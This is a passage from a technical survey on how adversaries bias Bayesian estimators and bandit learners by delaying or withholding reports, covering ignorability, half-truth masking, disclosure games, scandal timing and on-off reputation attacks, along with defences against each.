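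Heitjan and Rubin's *Ignorability and Coarse Data* extends the idea to data that show only that a value lies in some set, including rounded and censored values as well as missing ones. Silence about a test fits too, because the result could still be either value in the set {pass, fail}. Their version of the first condition, coarsening at random, requires every value in the set to have been equally likely to produce what was observed. For silence, this means that passes and failures must be late equally often.

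### How seldom the condition holds by luck

In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern found only one situation in which coarsening at random must hold, which is when the possible messages never overlap. If a learner can hear "1 or 2" or "3 or 4" about the roll of a four-sided die, each outcome fits exactly one message, so the speaker can't choose which to send. Silence overlaps with every other message, so this guarantee never applies to a stream with late reports.

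They also show that if only two messages are possible and they overlap, the condition fails unless the overlap has probability 0 or 1. For example, a reporter might report passing parts but never failing ones. The learner then hears either "pass" or nothing, and a passing part is compatible with both. The learner does not know in advance whether a part will pass, so this reporting cannot be ignorable. Randomly suppressing some passes would not fix this, because failures would still go unreported more often than passes.

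The three-prisoners puzzle shows the same problem with a reporter who never lies. Two of the prisoners a, b and c will be executed, and prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the others who will die. The jailer says "b". If prisoner a only rules out b's survival, his own chance of execution seems to fall from 2/3 to 1/2, and the answer "c" would have had the same effect. The correct chance depends on how the jailer chooses a name when b and c are both going to die. If he tosses a fair coin, prisoner a's chance of execution stays at 2/3. If he says "b" whenever he truthfully can, then prisoner a is certain to die if the answer is "c". Grünwald and Halpern prove that no way of choosing the name makes it correct, for both answers, to only rule out the named prisoner's survival.

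They trace the error to the set of possibilities the learner reasons over. A naive space lists only the states of the world, here the three possible survivors, while a sophisticated space also lists everything the learner might have heard in each state. For an estimator under a timing attack, the sophisticated space has to include when each report would have arrived. Bayes' rule always gives the right answer in the sophisticated space, but someone has to supply the probabilities for it.

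Ignorable reporting occurs typically when something unrelated to the results determines which of them are late. For example, if a courier collects the laboratory's reports only on weekdays, and the laboratory tests parts in no particular order, the weekend's results are late regardless of their values.

### Why the arrivals cannot settle the matter

We cannot test for coarsening at random by looking at the reports that came in, because any frequencies of messages could have come from a reporting process that satisfies the condition. Grünwald and Halpern discuss this theorem, which is due to Gill, van der Laan and Robins.

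In the example of the 20 tests, suppose that half of the parts pass and that each report of a failure has a one-half chance of being late, while passes are always reported on time. The buyer should then expect on-time passes from half of the tests, on-time failures from a quarter, and no report yet from a quarter. The expected shares are the same if two thirds of the parts pass and every report, good or bad, has a one-quarter chance of being late. So a buyer who always reads at the same point and never looks at the late reports cannot tell these two cases apart, even with many more batches.

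Waiting does help, because once all the results of an old batch are in, the buyer can compare how long passes and failures were delayed and so estimate both values of S. This works only if the laboratory treats new batches as it treated the old one. An adversary could, for example, report promptly for a year and hold back failures only before a large order.

### Two repairs for the 20 tests

If the buyer knows that the laboratory started 20 tests and that only failures are late, it can count every missing report as a failure. Fifteen reports have arrived, so the buyer adds five failures and the posterior is Beta(11, 11). The buyer does not need to know how often failures are late. To make this correction, a sequential estimator needs a third counter for outstanding tests, in addition to the two that store the Beta distribution. When a late failure arrives, the estimator must move it from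 the outstanding tests to the failures so that it doesn't count the same failure twice.

A buyer who doesn't know the number of tests can still make a correction if it knows that each failure has a one-half chance of being late. A test then produces an on-time pass with probability θ and an on-time failure with probability (1 − θ)/2. Among the reports that arrive on time, the share of passes is

θ / (θ + (1 − θ)/2) = 2θ / (1 + θ)

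and the likelihood of ten passes and five failures is proportional to θ¹⁰(1 − θ)⁵ / (1 + θ)¹⁵. This peaks at exactly 1/2. With the flat prior, the posterior mean is about 0.509 and the belief that more than half of the parts pass is about 0.52. The standard deviation is 0.124, compared with 0.104 for the buyer who can count, because the number of missing failures is now uncertain.

| What the buyer assumes | Posterior mean | Belief that θ exceeds 1/2 |
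|---|---|---|
| Lateness has nothing to do with the result | 0.647 | 0.895 |
| 20 tests started, and only failures are late | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Each failure has a one-half chance of being late, and the number of tests is unknown | 0.509 | 0.520 |
| 20 tests started, and any result may be late for any reason | 0.500 to 0.727 | 0.500 to 0.987 |

The method in the last row requires the least knowledge. The buyer computes the posterior twice, once assuming that all five unreported tests failed and once assuming that they all passed. If it would place the order in both cases, the delay does not affect its decision. Otherwise, it has a good reason to wait.

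The repair that uses a known rate is sensitive to errors in that rate. Suppose the laboratory holds back eight failures instead of five, while the buyer still believes the rate is one half. Ten passes and two failures arrive, and the buyer's likelihood peaks at 0.71. The buyer who can count the tests sees that eight are unreported and still arrives at Beta(11, 11).

A buyer who counts missing reports as failures is open to the opposite attack. If a rival wants the factory to look bad and holds back five passes, the buyer receives five passes and ten failures, adds five more failures for the missing reports, and gets a mean of 0.27. The buyer therefore has to know whether passes or failures are being delayed. A reporter who learns how the buyer treats missing reports may also change what it withholds, and the problem then becomes a game between the two.

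*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) handles an unknown reporting process differently. In its opening example, a speaker rolls a die and announces either "1, 2, 3 or 4" or "3, 4, 5 or 6". Given the announcement "1, 2, 3 or 4", naive conditioning assigns a probability of 1/4 to a three. If the speaker uses a fair coin to choose whenever both announcements are true, the correct probability is 1/6. No way of choosing between the announcements makes naive conditioning correct, so the paper proposes other update rules for learners who do not know how the speaker chooses.

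### Half-truths told to an unsuspecting observer

The buyer's worst error came from treating 15 reports as if they were a fair selection. In *Deception through Half-Truths*, Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2019) study an observer who makes the same kind of error when predicting tomorrow's state from part of today's. Today's state consists of n independent yes-or-no variables with known prior probabilities, and each of tomorrow's variables depends on some of today's. An attacker sees all of today's values and hides up to k of them. The observer applies Bayes' rule to the rest, uses the prior for each hidden value, and never suspects that anyone chose what to hide. The attacker may want to move the prediction as far as possible from the correct one, or as close as possible to a chosen target. This masking counts as a timing attack, like the deletions that Carreau and colleagues studied.

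They prove that the observer's beliefs can become as wrong as the measure of error allows. In a numerical version of their construction, a machine has 1,000 sensors, each with a 0.69% chance of raising an alarm today, and it will break down tomorrow if there is even one alarm. There are seven alarms on average, and the probability of none is about 0.1%. Suppose that seven sensors raise alarms today and the attacker hides exactly those. The observer sees 993 quiet sensors, gives each of the seven missing ones its prior 0.69% chance of an alarm, and concludes that the machine is about 95% likely to survive, although it is certain to fail. As the number of sensors n grows, with an alarm probability of (ln n)/n for each, the observer's confidence in the wrong answer approaches 100%.

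The attacker hid fewer than 1% of the readings here, so even a small share of missing data can cause a large error. The error depends on how much the missing readings could change the prediction. An observer who knew that only alarms go missing would have predicted the breakdown from a single missing reading.

Finding the best values to hide can be extremely hard. Estornell and colleagues show this by building a network around a logical formula. All of today's variables are true, but each is almost certainly false under the prior, so the observer treats any hidden variable as false. One of tomorrow's variables is true exactly when the formula is true. To change the observer's prediction for it, the attacker must choose which variables to hide so that the resulting true and false values satisfy the formula, and nobody knows a fast general method for finding such values. No fast algorithm can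 even guarantee an attack within a polynomial factor of the best one unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The problem gets easier as the network gets simpler. When each of tomorrow's variables depends only on how many of its inputs are true, there is still no fast way to get arbitrarily close to the best attack unless P = NP. If the dependence also never changes direction, a fast algorithm guarantees at least 1/n of the damage done by the best attack. When the dependence is linear, hiding a value does a fixed amount of damage regardless of what else is hidden, so the attacker can hide the k values that do the most damage.

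The hardness results offer a defender little reassurance, because they concern worst-case networks. In the example of the 20 tests, the attacker has nothing to compute, because hiding any failure raises the estimate by the same amount. In experiments on randomly generated networks, a greedy attack that repeatedly hides whichever value does the most additional damage was also highly effective. It did poorly only on networks built to defeat it, where the algorithm with the 1/n guarantee did better.

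Those experiments compare attacks with one another and with random masking on synthetic networks. The observer never suspects anything, so they provide no evidence about repairs. Estornell and colleagues justify assuming an unsuspecting observer by citing self-driving software without robust perception and trading algorithms that proved vulnerable to fake orders. These examples show that designers overlook adversaries, but the trading case involves false data, and neither shows how often attackers hide genuine data. *Learning Generative Deception Strategies in Combinatorial Masking Games* (2021) drops the assumption and treats masking as a game in which both sides reason about each other.

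### When the learner chooses what to test next

In the cases so far, the late reports would eventually have corrected the estimate. They may not do so if the learner's current beliefs determine which data it collects. The standard model of this situation is the multi-armed bandit. In each of T rounds, a learner chooses one of K options, called arms, and receives a random reward between 0 and 1. Its regret is the expected reward it gives up by not choosing the best arm every time. The gap Δ of an arm is the best arm's mean reward minus that arm's mean reward.

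Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, analyse rewards whose delay depends on their size. They give the example of online advertising, where a click registers at once but the absence of a click becomes clear only when the visitor leaves.

Such delays can reverse the ranking of the arms. Suppose the buyer now chooses between two factories. Factory A's parts pass 60% of the time, but half of its passes are reported late. Factory B's parts pass 40% of the time, and half of its failures are reported late. Among the reports that arrive on time, A's pass rate is 0.3/0.7, or 43%, and B's is 0.4/0.7, or 57%. The buyer therefore moves its orders to B and stops collecting the evidence that would have shown A to be better.

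Lancewicki and colleagues simulated this with three arms over 60,000 rounds, with gaps of 0.15 to 0.25. Successes of the best arm and failures of the other arms took 5,000 rounds to arrive, and all other reports arrived immediately. Successive elimination, a standard method, samples all remaining arms in turn and permanently drops any arm that seems clearly worse than another. It dropped the best arm and could not bring it back when the delayed reports arrived, so its regret kept growing in proportion to time. UCB, another standard method, always picks the arm with the highest plausible mean. It favoured the wrong arms early on and never made up the loss.

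Their correction is similar to the one in the last row of the table. For each arm, the learner computes an upper estimate that counts every missing reward as 1 and a lower estimate that counts every missing reward as 0. For the 20 tests, these estimates are 15/20 and 10/20. The learner then widens the gap between them by the usual margin for sampling error, and drops an arm only if its upper limit is below another arm's lower limit. A bandit learner can always do this because it chooses the tests itself and so has a count of them. In the simulation, this method, called optimistic-pessimistic elimination, had lower regret than UCB.

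### What value-dependent delay costs

Let d(q) be the number of rounds within which a share q of the reports arrives, and let B be the ordinary regret without delays, which grows like the sum of (log T)/Δ over the inferior arms. Up to constant factors, Lancewicki and colleagues prove these limits on regret:

- If delays are independent of rewards, the regret is at most B/q + d(q), for whichever q makes this smallest.
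- If delays depend on rewards, the regret is at most B + log K · d(1 − Δ/4), where Δ is the smallest gap.

The learner can choose q = 1/2 and ignore the slowest half of the reports if delays are independent of the reported values, since the fastest half is then a fair sample. When delays depend on the values, the missing reports may all shift the estimate in the same direction, so the learner must wait until the missing share is small compared with the gap. For a gap of 0.1, the learner must wait for 97.5% of the reports.

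Two cases show why no algorithm can avoid the wait. Let arm 1 have a mean of 0.5. For both arms, 80% of the reports arrive at once, half of them successes, and the other 20% take 10,000 rounds. Arm 2's mean is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 if its late reports are all successes, and 0.4 if they are all failures. A learner can't tell these two cases apart for 10,000 rounds, so in one of them it loses an average of at least 0.05 per round, or 500 in total. If the same 20% of reports were late for reasons unrelated to the rewards, the learner could ignore them and would need only about a quarter more rounds to collect the same number of reports.

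Delay can increase regret even if it carries no information. With a constant delay of d rounds, UCB's regret can increase by an amount proportional to K · d, because it keeps choosing an arm that looked good until the poor results arrive. Successive elimination's regret increases by only about d, since it spreads its choices over all the arms while it waits. An adversary that can only slow the whole stream down would therefore harm UCB more than it would harm successive elimination.

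Thompson sampling is the Bayesian counterpart of these methods. It keeps a posterior for each arm, draws one value from each, and chooses the arm with the highest draw. *Thompson Sampling with Unrestricted Delays* (2022) analyses it mainly for delays that may differ between arms but are independent of the rewards. That analysis therefore does not cover an adversary who delays rewards according to their size.

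### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has clarified how delays that an adversary chooses without regard to rewards differ from delays that depend on them. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) covers arbitrary sequences of delays. When each arm's losses come from a fixed distribution, the delays add a term to the regret that depends on how many reports are outstanding but does not grow with the number of rounds, though it does grow if an adversary also chooses the losses.

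Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour (2026), in *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay*, study learners that estimate one weight for each of an option's n numerical features, so a report about one option changes the estimates for others. When delays do not depend on losses, the extra loss they cause does not increase with n, even if an adaptive adversary picks the delays. When delays do depend on losses, the extra loss is the largest average delay multiplied by √n, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better in general. With 100 features, √n is ten. This factor does not apply to learners that treat each option separately. Most practical estimators share information between cases, so results for separate options may understate how much loss-dependent delays can harm them.

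The elimination method of Lancewicki and colleagues needs timely reports from the best arm to identify it as good. They also describe a variant of UCB that does without those reports, but its limit on regret adds up the delays of all the inferior arms. They left open whether a learner could do without timely reports from the best arm and still have a limit that depends only on the delay of the slowest inferior arm. *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (Han, 2026) gives a method that achieves both, though with extra logarithmic factors. Like the UCB variant, it counts every missing reward as 1. It also keeps the lowest upper limit that each arm has had, and divides its choices evenly among the arms close to the leader. An inferior arm can look good for a while because its failures are reported late, but as the learner keeps choosing it, the older failures arrive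 and its upper limit falls.

Han also finds how much an adversary must permanently withhold to defeat every learner. If an inferior arm has a gap of Δ and a share cΔ of its reports never arrives, the method still finds the best arm for any c below 1, though the number of samples it needs can grow like 1/(1 − c)². At c = 1, every learner has regret proportional to T in the worst case. For example, two arms might have identical visible reports and each lose 10% of their reports forever. If one arm's lost reports are all successes and the other's are all failures, their means differ by 0.1, but no amount of data reveals which arm is better.

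Han's method counts missing reports as successes, so missing successes from an inferior arm do not hurt it. Only missing failures can cause errors, as in the 20 tests. The result is from a preprint, and the constants in its main bound are in the thousands, so it is more useful for showing what a learner can achieve than for predicting losses. Han notes that the elimination method of Lancewicki and colleagues can do better when reports from the best arm arrive promptly.

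The regret bounds for value-dependent delay assume that each round's reward and delay are drawn from a fixed joint distribution, independently of earlier rounds. This fits an oblivious adversary, which commits to a rule such as "hold back half of B's failures". An adaptive adversary could change its rule depending on which arm is leading. The upper and lower estimates of Lancewicki and colleagues would still bracket the average of all the rewards, because they do so for any pattern of missing reports, but the adversary could keep them far apart for as long as its timing budget lasted.

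## Modelling a reporter who chooses the timing

Most corrections for delayed reports assume that the reporter always follows the same rule. Economists instead model the reporter and the learner as players in a game. The reporter chooses when to report, and the learner, who knows what the reporter wants, considers why a report has come now or why none has come yet.

### Reading silence when there may be nothing to report

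Suppose a firm has a project whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A firm that knows the value can prove it, and it wants investors' estimate to be as high as possible at the reading time. If investors are sure that the firm knows, it cannot hide a low value by staying silent. A firm with a value of 90 will disclose, because investors would otherwise value it at the average of the silent firms. Its disclosure lowers that average, so a firm at 70 discloses too, and so on down to zero. Economists call this unravelling, and Grossman, Hart and Milgrom established it around 1980.

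Firms nevertheless keep bad news to themselves. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers an explanation. In its model, investors do not know whether the manager has anything to report, and a manager with nothing to report cannot prove it. A manager can therefore withhold bad news without investors knowing that there is any.

We can solve a small version of this game. Let p be the probability that the firm knows the project's value by the reading time, and let m be the investors' estimate after silence. An informed firm discloses any value above m and hides the rest. The silent firms are then the uninformed ones, whose values average 50, and the informed ones with values below m, whose values average m/2. The investors' estimate is correct if it equals the average over both groups:

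m = [(1 − p) · 50 + p · (m/100) · (m/2)] / [(1 − p) + p · (m/100)]

The solution is m = 100 · √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)). For p = 3/4, m is 33.3 and half of all firms are silent. Half of the silent firms know nothing and average 50, while the other half know that their value is low and average 16.7. The average over all silent firms is therefore 33.3, which matches m. As p approaches 1, m falls to zero, which is the unravelling result.

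Naive investors would leave their estimate at 50 after silence. The firm would then hide every value below 50, and the average estimate would be 59.4. Investors who solve the game have an average estimate of 50, as Bayes' rule requires, but they still do not learn the values that the firm hides. They can get the firm to disclose more of these values by checking whether it has any information, even if they cannot see what the information is. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* shows that the firm discloses above a lower threshold when investors are more likely to know whether it is informed.

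An estimator that uses market prices in place of beliefs can be biased even if its model of disclosure is correct, because the prices themselves can be biased. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) finds that a stock can trade above its expected cash flows when investors are unsure whether the manager is informed.

### Waiting for other news

A firm with several chances to disclose also has to consider what investors may learn from other sources. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) adds public news to Dye's setting. Suppose the firm knows its project is worth 40, and investors value silent firms at 33. In a week, news about the whole market will move that figure to 50 or 16, with equal probability. If the firm discloses now, investors will value the project at 40 from then on. If it waits,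 it can stay silent after good news and be valued at 50, or disclose after bad news and be valued at 40. Compared with disclosing now, waiting lowers the valuation by 7 for one week and raises it by 5 on average in every week that follows.

In a summary of the paper, Acharya compares the decision to exercising a financial option, because disclosure is irreversible. Firms may disclose nothing before public news is due. Bad public news can then trigger immediate disclosures, while good news slows them down, so negative announcements cluster. If five firms announce setbacks on the same day, a learner should therefore not conclude that the setbacks all happened that day, since the firms may have known about them for weeks.

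*Not Only What but also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2011) shows that a late report can be a good sign, though it seems natural to be suspicious of one. In the paper's model, a manager may learn two noisy measurements of the firm's value, each at one of two dates. The manager discloses only one, and investors wonder whether the manager is hiding a second. In any equilibrium, disclosing a given measurement at the second date leads to a final price at least as high as disclosing it at the first.

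The reason is that investors also learn from the manager's silence at the first date. If the manager already had the hidden measurement then, it must have been too low to be worth disclosing on its own. This rules out some moderately low values that are below the investors' current estimate of the missing measurement, which raises that estimate. In the project example, learning that no informed silent firm has a value between 20 and 33.3 would raise the average of the remaining silent firms from 33.3 to 35.

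### Releasing a scandal before an election

Guttman and colleagues assume that investors can verify a disclosure at once. If checking takes time, a late release gives the public less chance to find out that something is wrong. In February 2012, six days before a presidential election, Russian state television reported a plot to kill Vladimir Putin and said it had known about the plot for ten days. As Gratton and colleagues recount, political commentators questioned both the timing and the story.

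In *When to Drop a Bombshell*, Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin (2017) model an opposition party that may come across damaging material about a president seeking re-election. The party knows whether the material is real or fake and chooses when to release it. Voters then scrutinise it until election day. Early release is credible because it exposes the material to more scrutiny. In the equilibrium they focus on, a party with real material releases it at once, while a party with fake material waits and may never release it.

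Someone who times the release of a fake scandal is tampering with the data. The same reasoning applies to true announcements, such as news that investigators have reopened a case, if the sender privately knows what further scrutiny is likely to show.

Gratton and colleagues derive exact beliefs for a version in which material reaches the party at a constant rate α and voters expose fakes at a constant rate λ. Let T be election day and μ_T the voters' belief that the president is unfit for office if the party releases nothing. Once the campaign is late enough for fakes to appear, a release at time t moves that belief to

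μ(t) = μ_T / (1 − μ_T · (e^(λ(T − t)) − 1))

With an initial belief of 0.5, a campaign lasting one unit of time, α = 1 and λ = 2, no fakes appear in the first 46% of the campaign, so voters fully believe anything released by then. A release halfway through moves their belief to 0.81, and one three quarters of the way through moves it to 0.43. Although 0.43 is below the initial belief, a party with real material still prefers releasing it to staying silent, because silence until the election leaves belief at 0.34. A party with fake material is indifferent between the two, because the risk of exposure cancels out the gain. The probability of a release before the election is 0.63 for a party with real material, which is the chance that the material arrives in time, and 0.28 for a party with fake material.

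The evidence on scandals is suggestive but thin. Gratton and colleagues classified 15 scandals from the first terms of five US presidents between 1977 and 2008 as real or fake, using later reporting, court decisions and books. Most of the fake ones first appeared in the last quarter before the election, whereas the real ones were scattered across the term. A test of whether the two groups have the same timing gave a p-value of 0.114. Restricting the test to the last 60 weeks lowered the p-value to 0.003 but left only ten scandals.

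Gratton and colleagues also examined US companies that first sold shares to the public between 1983 and 2016. The model predicts that firms with poor prospects will leave investors less time between the announcement and the first day of trading. In a sample of 403 offerings, firms whose shares did worse than the market over the next five years did leave less time, and the pattern fitted the model's prediction. When the researchers measured performance over three years, using 529 offerings, the timing again differed between good and bad firms, but the test rejected the exact ordering that the model predicts. They acknowledge that the data cannot show whether bad firms hurried for strategic reasons.

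### Influencing when a receiver detects a change

Some senders can influence the quality of the evidence as well as its timing. Budkuley and Choudhari (2026), in *Interactive Bayesian Deception under Strategic Timing*, model a sender who knows when a hidden change occurs and a receiver who must detect it. Their motivating example is a fund that holds a failing asset and wants a rating agency to notice late. The sender first fixes how likely each signal will be before and after the change, and the receiver knows these probabilities. The receiver incurs a loss for a false alarm, or a loss that grows with each period of delay. It can also pay for probes, such as extra audits. Its best strategy is to stop and act when its belief that the change has happened reaches a threshold, which varies with its beliefs about the timing of the change.

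The receiver knows how the signals work, so its beliefs are right on average. The sender exploits the receiver's threshold for acting, much as the prosecutor does in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example. Suppose the change happens at time 1 with probability 0.2, and the receiver acts at time 1 if its belief in this reaches 0.3, so it does not act without a signal. The sender can design an alarm that always sounds if the change happens at time 1 and also sounds in seven twelfths of the other cases. The alarm sounds two thirds of the time and raises the receiver's belief to exactly 0.3, so the receiver acts whenever it sounds.

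In Budkuley and Choudhari's version of this example, the sender gains only when the receiver acts at time 1 and the change happened then. The alarm raises the sender's expected gain from 0 to 0.2, which they describe as a strict benefit of deception, but the sender would also get 0.2 by telling the truth. The danger is clearer if the sender gains whenever the receiver acts at time 1. An honest sender then gains 20% of the time, while one who uses the alarm gains 67% of the time.

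A probe that reveals the truth without any influence from the sender would bring the 67% back down to 20%. Budkuley and Choudhari claim in their introduction that probing strictly lowers the sender's maximum gain, but they argue only that probing cannot raise it. In their model, the sender also designs the answers to the probes. If nothing restricts that design, the sender can make every probe return the same signals, and probing achieves nothing. To benefit from probing, a receiver needs some evidence that the sender does not control.

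### When genuine reports teach nothing

A learner who understands a reporter perfectly can still learn nothing from an endless stream of genuine reports. *Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence* (Bird and Frug, 2025) shows when this can happen. In its basic model, a reporter sees two independent results in each period and must disclose exactly one.

Imagine that a laboratory tests two parts a day from a factory and reports one of the results. The factory is either good, in which case 60% of its parts pass, or bad, in which case 40% do. A laboratory that reports a pass only when both parts pass will do so on 36% of days if the factory is good. One that reports a pass whenever it can will do so on 64% of days if the factory is bad. The laboratory can choose any rate in between, so it can report passes on exactly half of the days whichever kind of factory it is testing. The buyer knows this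 and correctly ignores the reports. In general, if θ_G and θ_B are the pass rates of good and bad factories, the laboratory can block learning when

θ_G² ≤ 1 − (1 − θ_B)²

A buyer who treats each report as a random choice from the day's two results does much worse. If the factory is bad and the laboratory reports a pass whenever it can, 64% of the reports are passes. On that assumption, this rate fits a good factory better than a bad one, so the buyer eventually becomes almost certain that the factory is good.

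A laboratory that wants orders can do better than blocking learning from the start. Suppose the buyer begins with a belief of 0.3 that the factory is good, and orders on any day when that belief is at least 0.6. If the buyer learned the truth, it would end up ordering with probability 0.3. Bird and Frug show that a laboratory that knows the truth can raise this probability arbitrarily close to 0.5, the highest value consistent with an average belief of 0.3. Roughly, it hides failures until the buyer's belief reaches 0.6, then makes its reports uninformative so that the belief never falls again. The laboratory cannot get so close to the maximum if a single favourable report would lift the buyer's initial belief to the threshold.

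A reporter can prevent learning without knowing more than the learner at the outset. Bird and Frug describe a bureaucrat who wants to prevent a reform and starts out as ignorant as the politician who would order it. Each result points to the correct reform with probability 0.6. In each of seven periods, the bureaucrat discloses one of two results at random and remembers the other. By then the bureaucrat has enough private information to make all later reports uninformative. The politician's belief then stays fixed at a value between 0.055 and 0.945, so a politician who requires 95% confidence never acts. If each result is instead correct with probability 0.8, no strategy can stop the politician from learning the truth in the long run.

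Bird and Frug's general theorem compares the sets of report patterns that the reporter could produce in each state of the world. If the sets do not overlap, the learner eventually finds the truth whatever the reporter does. If they share more than one pattern, a reporter who knows the state and can commit to a strategy can produce almost any long-run distribution of beliefs whose average equals the prior.

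A defender can use this to design a rule for testing and disclosure. Suppose the laboratory must test five parts a day and may hide only one result. A good factory then yields at least 2.01 reported passes a day on average, and a bad one at most 1.99, so the buyer will eventually learn which it is. The gap is so small that learning this from averages alone could take tens of thousands of days. With ten tests a day and one hidden result, the gap is a full pass a day. The buyer needs to know the pass rates and enforce the disclosure rule, but does not need to know what the laboratory wants.

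### What a wrong model of the reporter costs

The correction for silence depends on what the reporter wants and knows. Suppose the firm with the project knows the project's value with probability 75%, but investors may assume a different probability. The table assumes that the firm knows what value investors will infer from silence and discloses any value above it.

| Investors' belief that the firm knows the value | Their estimate after silence | Correct estimate after silence | Their average estimate (should be 50) |
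|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (naive) | 50 | 35 | 59.4 |
| 50% | 41.4 | 33.8 | 54.3 |
| 75% (correct) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 50 |
| 96% | 16.7 | 36.1 | 42.7 |
| 100% | 0 | 50 | 37.5 |

Investors who assume the worst are less accurate than naive ones. They force the firm to disclose everything it knows, but they treat a firm that knows nothing as worthless. A rival could exploit this by delaying the firm's disclosures.

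A mistake about the reporter's goal can bias the estimate even more. Suppose that investors have the correct 75%, but the firm secretly wants a low estimate because it plans to buy back its own shares. It discloses only values below 33.3. Investors still estimate 33.3 when a firm is silent, although the silent firms' values now average 61.1, and the investors' average estimate falls to 29.2. Naive investors' estimates would have averaged 40.6 with the same firm, so correcting in the wrong direction more than doubles the error.

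Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2016), in *Timing Decisions in Organizations*, find that the direction of an informed adviser's bias is also crucial to how much the adviser can credibly communicate about when to act. They find that an adviser who prefers a late decision often reveals everything.

Investors who deal with many such firms can detect some of these mistakes. Those who believe the 50% figure expect silence 71% of the time but see it only 56% of the time. The firm that wants a low estimate reveals its motive with its first disclosure, because a firm that wanted a high one would never disclose a value below 33.3. But it stays silent three times in four, so investors who have to make a single decision may not see a disclosure first.

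Equilibrium calculations assume that the learner's model is correct, and they usually also assume common knowledge, meaning that both sides know the set-up, know that the other side knows it, and so on without end. Guttman and colleagues assume common knowledge of the structure of their game and all its parameters. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026), which studies users who may misreport their data to a machine-learning system, assumes it for the prior, the possible reports and both sides' goals. For the firm with the project, the range of values, the 75%, the firm's wish for a high estimate and the reading time would all have to be common knowledge. An adversary has good reason to keep most of these secret.

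Even with common knowledge, a learner may not know how to interpret silence, because a game can have several equilibria. The scandal model also has an equilibrium in which the party never releases anything before the election, because voters would treat any release as fake. Silence then carries no information, so belief stays at 0.5 instead of falling to 0.34 as it does in the equilibrium described earlier. Gratton and colleagues exclude the silent equilibrium with an extra assumption about how voters interpret an unexpected release. A learner who relies on the 0.34 therefore also assumes that the reporter expects this interpretation.

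## Protecting estimators that track a changing quantity

The factory's pass rate, the value of the firm's project and the president's fitness for office all stayed fixed while the learner gathered evidence about them. Many estimators track something that changes, such as the position of a car, the state of a power grid or the honesty of an online seller. An old report is then less informative about the present than a new one, so the date of a report is part of the evidence. The order of the reports matters even if the learner has received all of them and makes no approximations.

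### What a forgetting factor does to order

The simplest way to track a changing quantity is to multiply the weight of old evidence by a forgetting factor at every step. Suppose a buyer uses a factor of 0.9 to rate a seller from good and bad reports. The latest report has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on. The estimate is the total weight of the good reports divided by the total weight of all reports.

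If ten bad reports come first and ten good ones follow, the good reports have a total weight of 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁹ = 6.51. Each bad report is ten steps older than the corresponding good one, so the bad reports have a total weight of 0.9¹⁰ · 6.51 = 2.27. Ignoring the prior, the estimate is 6.51/8.78, or about 0.74. Reversing the order gives about 0.26. Without forgetting, either order gives 0.5.

With a forgetting factor of λ, n bad reports followed by n good ones give an estimate of 1/(1 + λⁿ). A factor closer to one makes the order matter less, but it also makes the estimator slower to respond to a real change.

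| Forgetting factor | Estimate after ten bad reports, then ten good ones | Bad reports needed to bring a long perfect record below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 0.63 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 0.53 | 69 |
| 1 (no forgetting) | 0.50 | More than the number of good reports so far |

The designer also has to decide when a report starts to age. If it ages from the day it arrives, anyone who controls delivery can save up old bad reports and release them together. Twenty reports that alternated between good and bad can then produce an estimate of 0.26. Ageing each report from the date of the event it describes prevents this, as long as the dates are accurate.

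Delay can still do lasting harm when the quantity changes. If the quantity is fixed, a late report has its full effect once it arrives. But if the estimator multiplies a report's weight by 0.9 for each step since the event, a report that arrives 22 steps late has less than a tenth of its original weight. An adversary who can delay a report that long does almost as well as one who can withhold it forever.

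### On-off attacks on reputation systems

In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) apply the coin learner's arithmetic to traders, counting positive and negative feedback instead of heads and tails. Because traders' behaviour can change, the paper also offers a version with a forgetting factor, and warns that the order of feedback is important in that version. ElSalamouny et al. (2009) explain that the underlying Beta model assumes each party succeeds with a fixed probability. The forgetting factor makes the estimator respond to change, but it doesn't describe how behaviour changes.

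In an on-off attack, the subject of the reports alternates between good and bad conduct to stay trusted. *On-Off Attacks Mitigation against Trust Systems in Wireless Sensor Networks* considers sensors captured by an enemy that behave well often enough to escape detection. Every report about them can be true and prompt, because the adversary controls the timing by choosing when the sensors behave well or badly. Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings, partly by praising each other and partly through honest sales.

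Suppose a seller repeats a cycle of ten bad deals and ten good ones, and buyers check the rating only at the end of each good spell. With a factor of 0.9, they see a rating of 0.74 every time, although half of the deals are bad. The rating averaged over the whole cycle is exactly 0.5, so the seller's advantage comes entirely from when buyers check. Buyers can remove this advantage by checking at times the seller can't predict.

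Another defence is to forget good conduct faster than bad. Sun, Han and Liu (2008) review weaknesses of trust systems and defences against them in *Defense of trust management vulnerabilities in distributed networks*. If the factor stays at 0.9 for good reports but rises to 0.98 for bad ones, the seller who alternates ten bad deals with ten good ones has a rating of only 0.25 at the end of each good spell.

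This protection also harms honest parties. A seller whose deals go wrong by accident 5% of the time would have an average rating of about 0.79 instead of 0.95. Recovery is slower too. If a seller with a long perfect record has ten failures in a row, getting back to a rating of 0.9 takes 18 good reports when both factors are 0.9, but 105 with the slower factor for bad reports.

Trust systems often include a redemption scheme, which lets a party regain trust after misbehaving. Chae, DiPippo and Sun (2015), in *Trust management for defending on-off attacks*, identify vulnerabilities in existing schemes and propose one that tries to distinguish temporary errors from disguised malice. They tested it in a simulated sensor network, where they knew which nodes were malicious, but an operator tuning such a scheme on a real network usually doesn't know this.

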